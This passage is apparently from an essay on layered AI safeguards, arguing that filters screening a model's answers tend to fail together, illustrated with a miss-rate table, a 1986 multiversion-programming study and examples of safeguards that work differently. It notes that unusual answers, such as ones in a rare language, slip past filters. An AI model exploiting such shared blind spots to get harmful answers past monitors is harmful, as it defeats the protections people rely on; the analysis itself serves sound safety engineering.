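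### When safeguards fail together

A company can also try to create a reserve by using several safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons, for example, include programs that screen conversations, access controls, and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. A commenter on Byrnes's post compared this approach to building reliable systems from unreliable parts, a familiar task in computer engineering.

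If safeguards fail independently, adding more of them greatly reduces the number of harmful answers that get through. Two filters that each miss 1 harmful answer in 100 would both miss only 1 in 10,000, and a third filter with the same miss rate would reduce that to 1 in a million.

But some answers are harder to catch than others. Suppose 99% of a model's harmful answers are of a familiar kind, and each filter misses 0.1% of those. The other 1% are unusual, perhaps because they are in a rare language, and each filter misses 90% of them. Each filter still misses about 1 answer in 100 overall, but adding more filters now helps very little:

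| Number of filters | Missed by all, if failures are independent | Missed by all, in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 123 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 137 |

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program. They ran every version on a million inputs and found that different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

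AI safeguards may have even more in common, because a company may train its filters on similar examples or build them from the same language model. Having several copies of one model vote on an answer would provide almost no protection against a mistake they all make. A ductile table leg still carries load after it yields, but a filter that doesn't recognise a harmful answer does nothing to stop it. The other filters then have to deal with the cases that are hardest to recognise.

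Safeguards are more useful as a reserve when they work in different ways. Varshney's example is an airship filled with a gas that can't burn, which rules out a hydrogen fire even if every other precaution fails. Similarly, a model with no connection to a hospital's drug pumps can't change a patient's dose, however strange the request. This kind of limit doesn't depend on recognising danger, but it also stops the model from doing useful work with the pumps.

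Handing difficult cases to a person can also help if the model or a filter can identify them. But human review takes time, and Varshney and Alemzadeh note that when a system has to act within milliseconds, the only practical fallback is an automatic stop.

Companies can measure how well their filters work together, without assuming that they are independent, by running all of them on the same harmful answers and counting how many get past every filter. By the 3/n rule, showing that two filters together miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmful answers with no misses. In the example, a representative sample of that size would contain about 300 unusual answers, and about 243 of them would get past both filters. But if the testers collected only familiar answers, they would probably see no misses.

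The testers may also share the filters' weaknesses. Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments. If closely related models answer the requests, screen the answers and write the tests, a harmful answer that none of them recognises could get through undetected.
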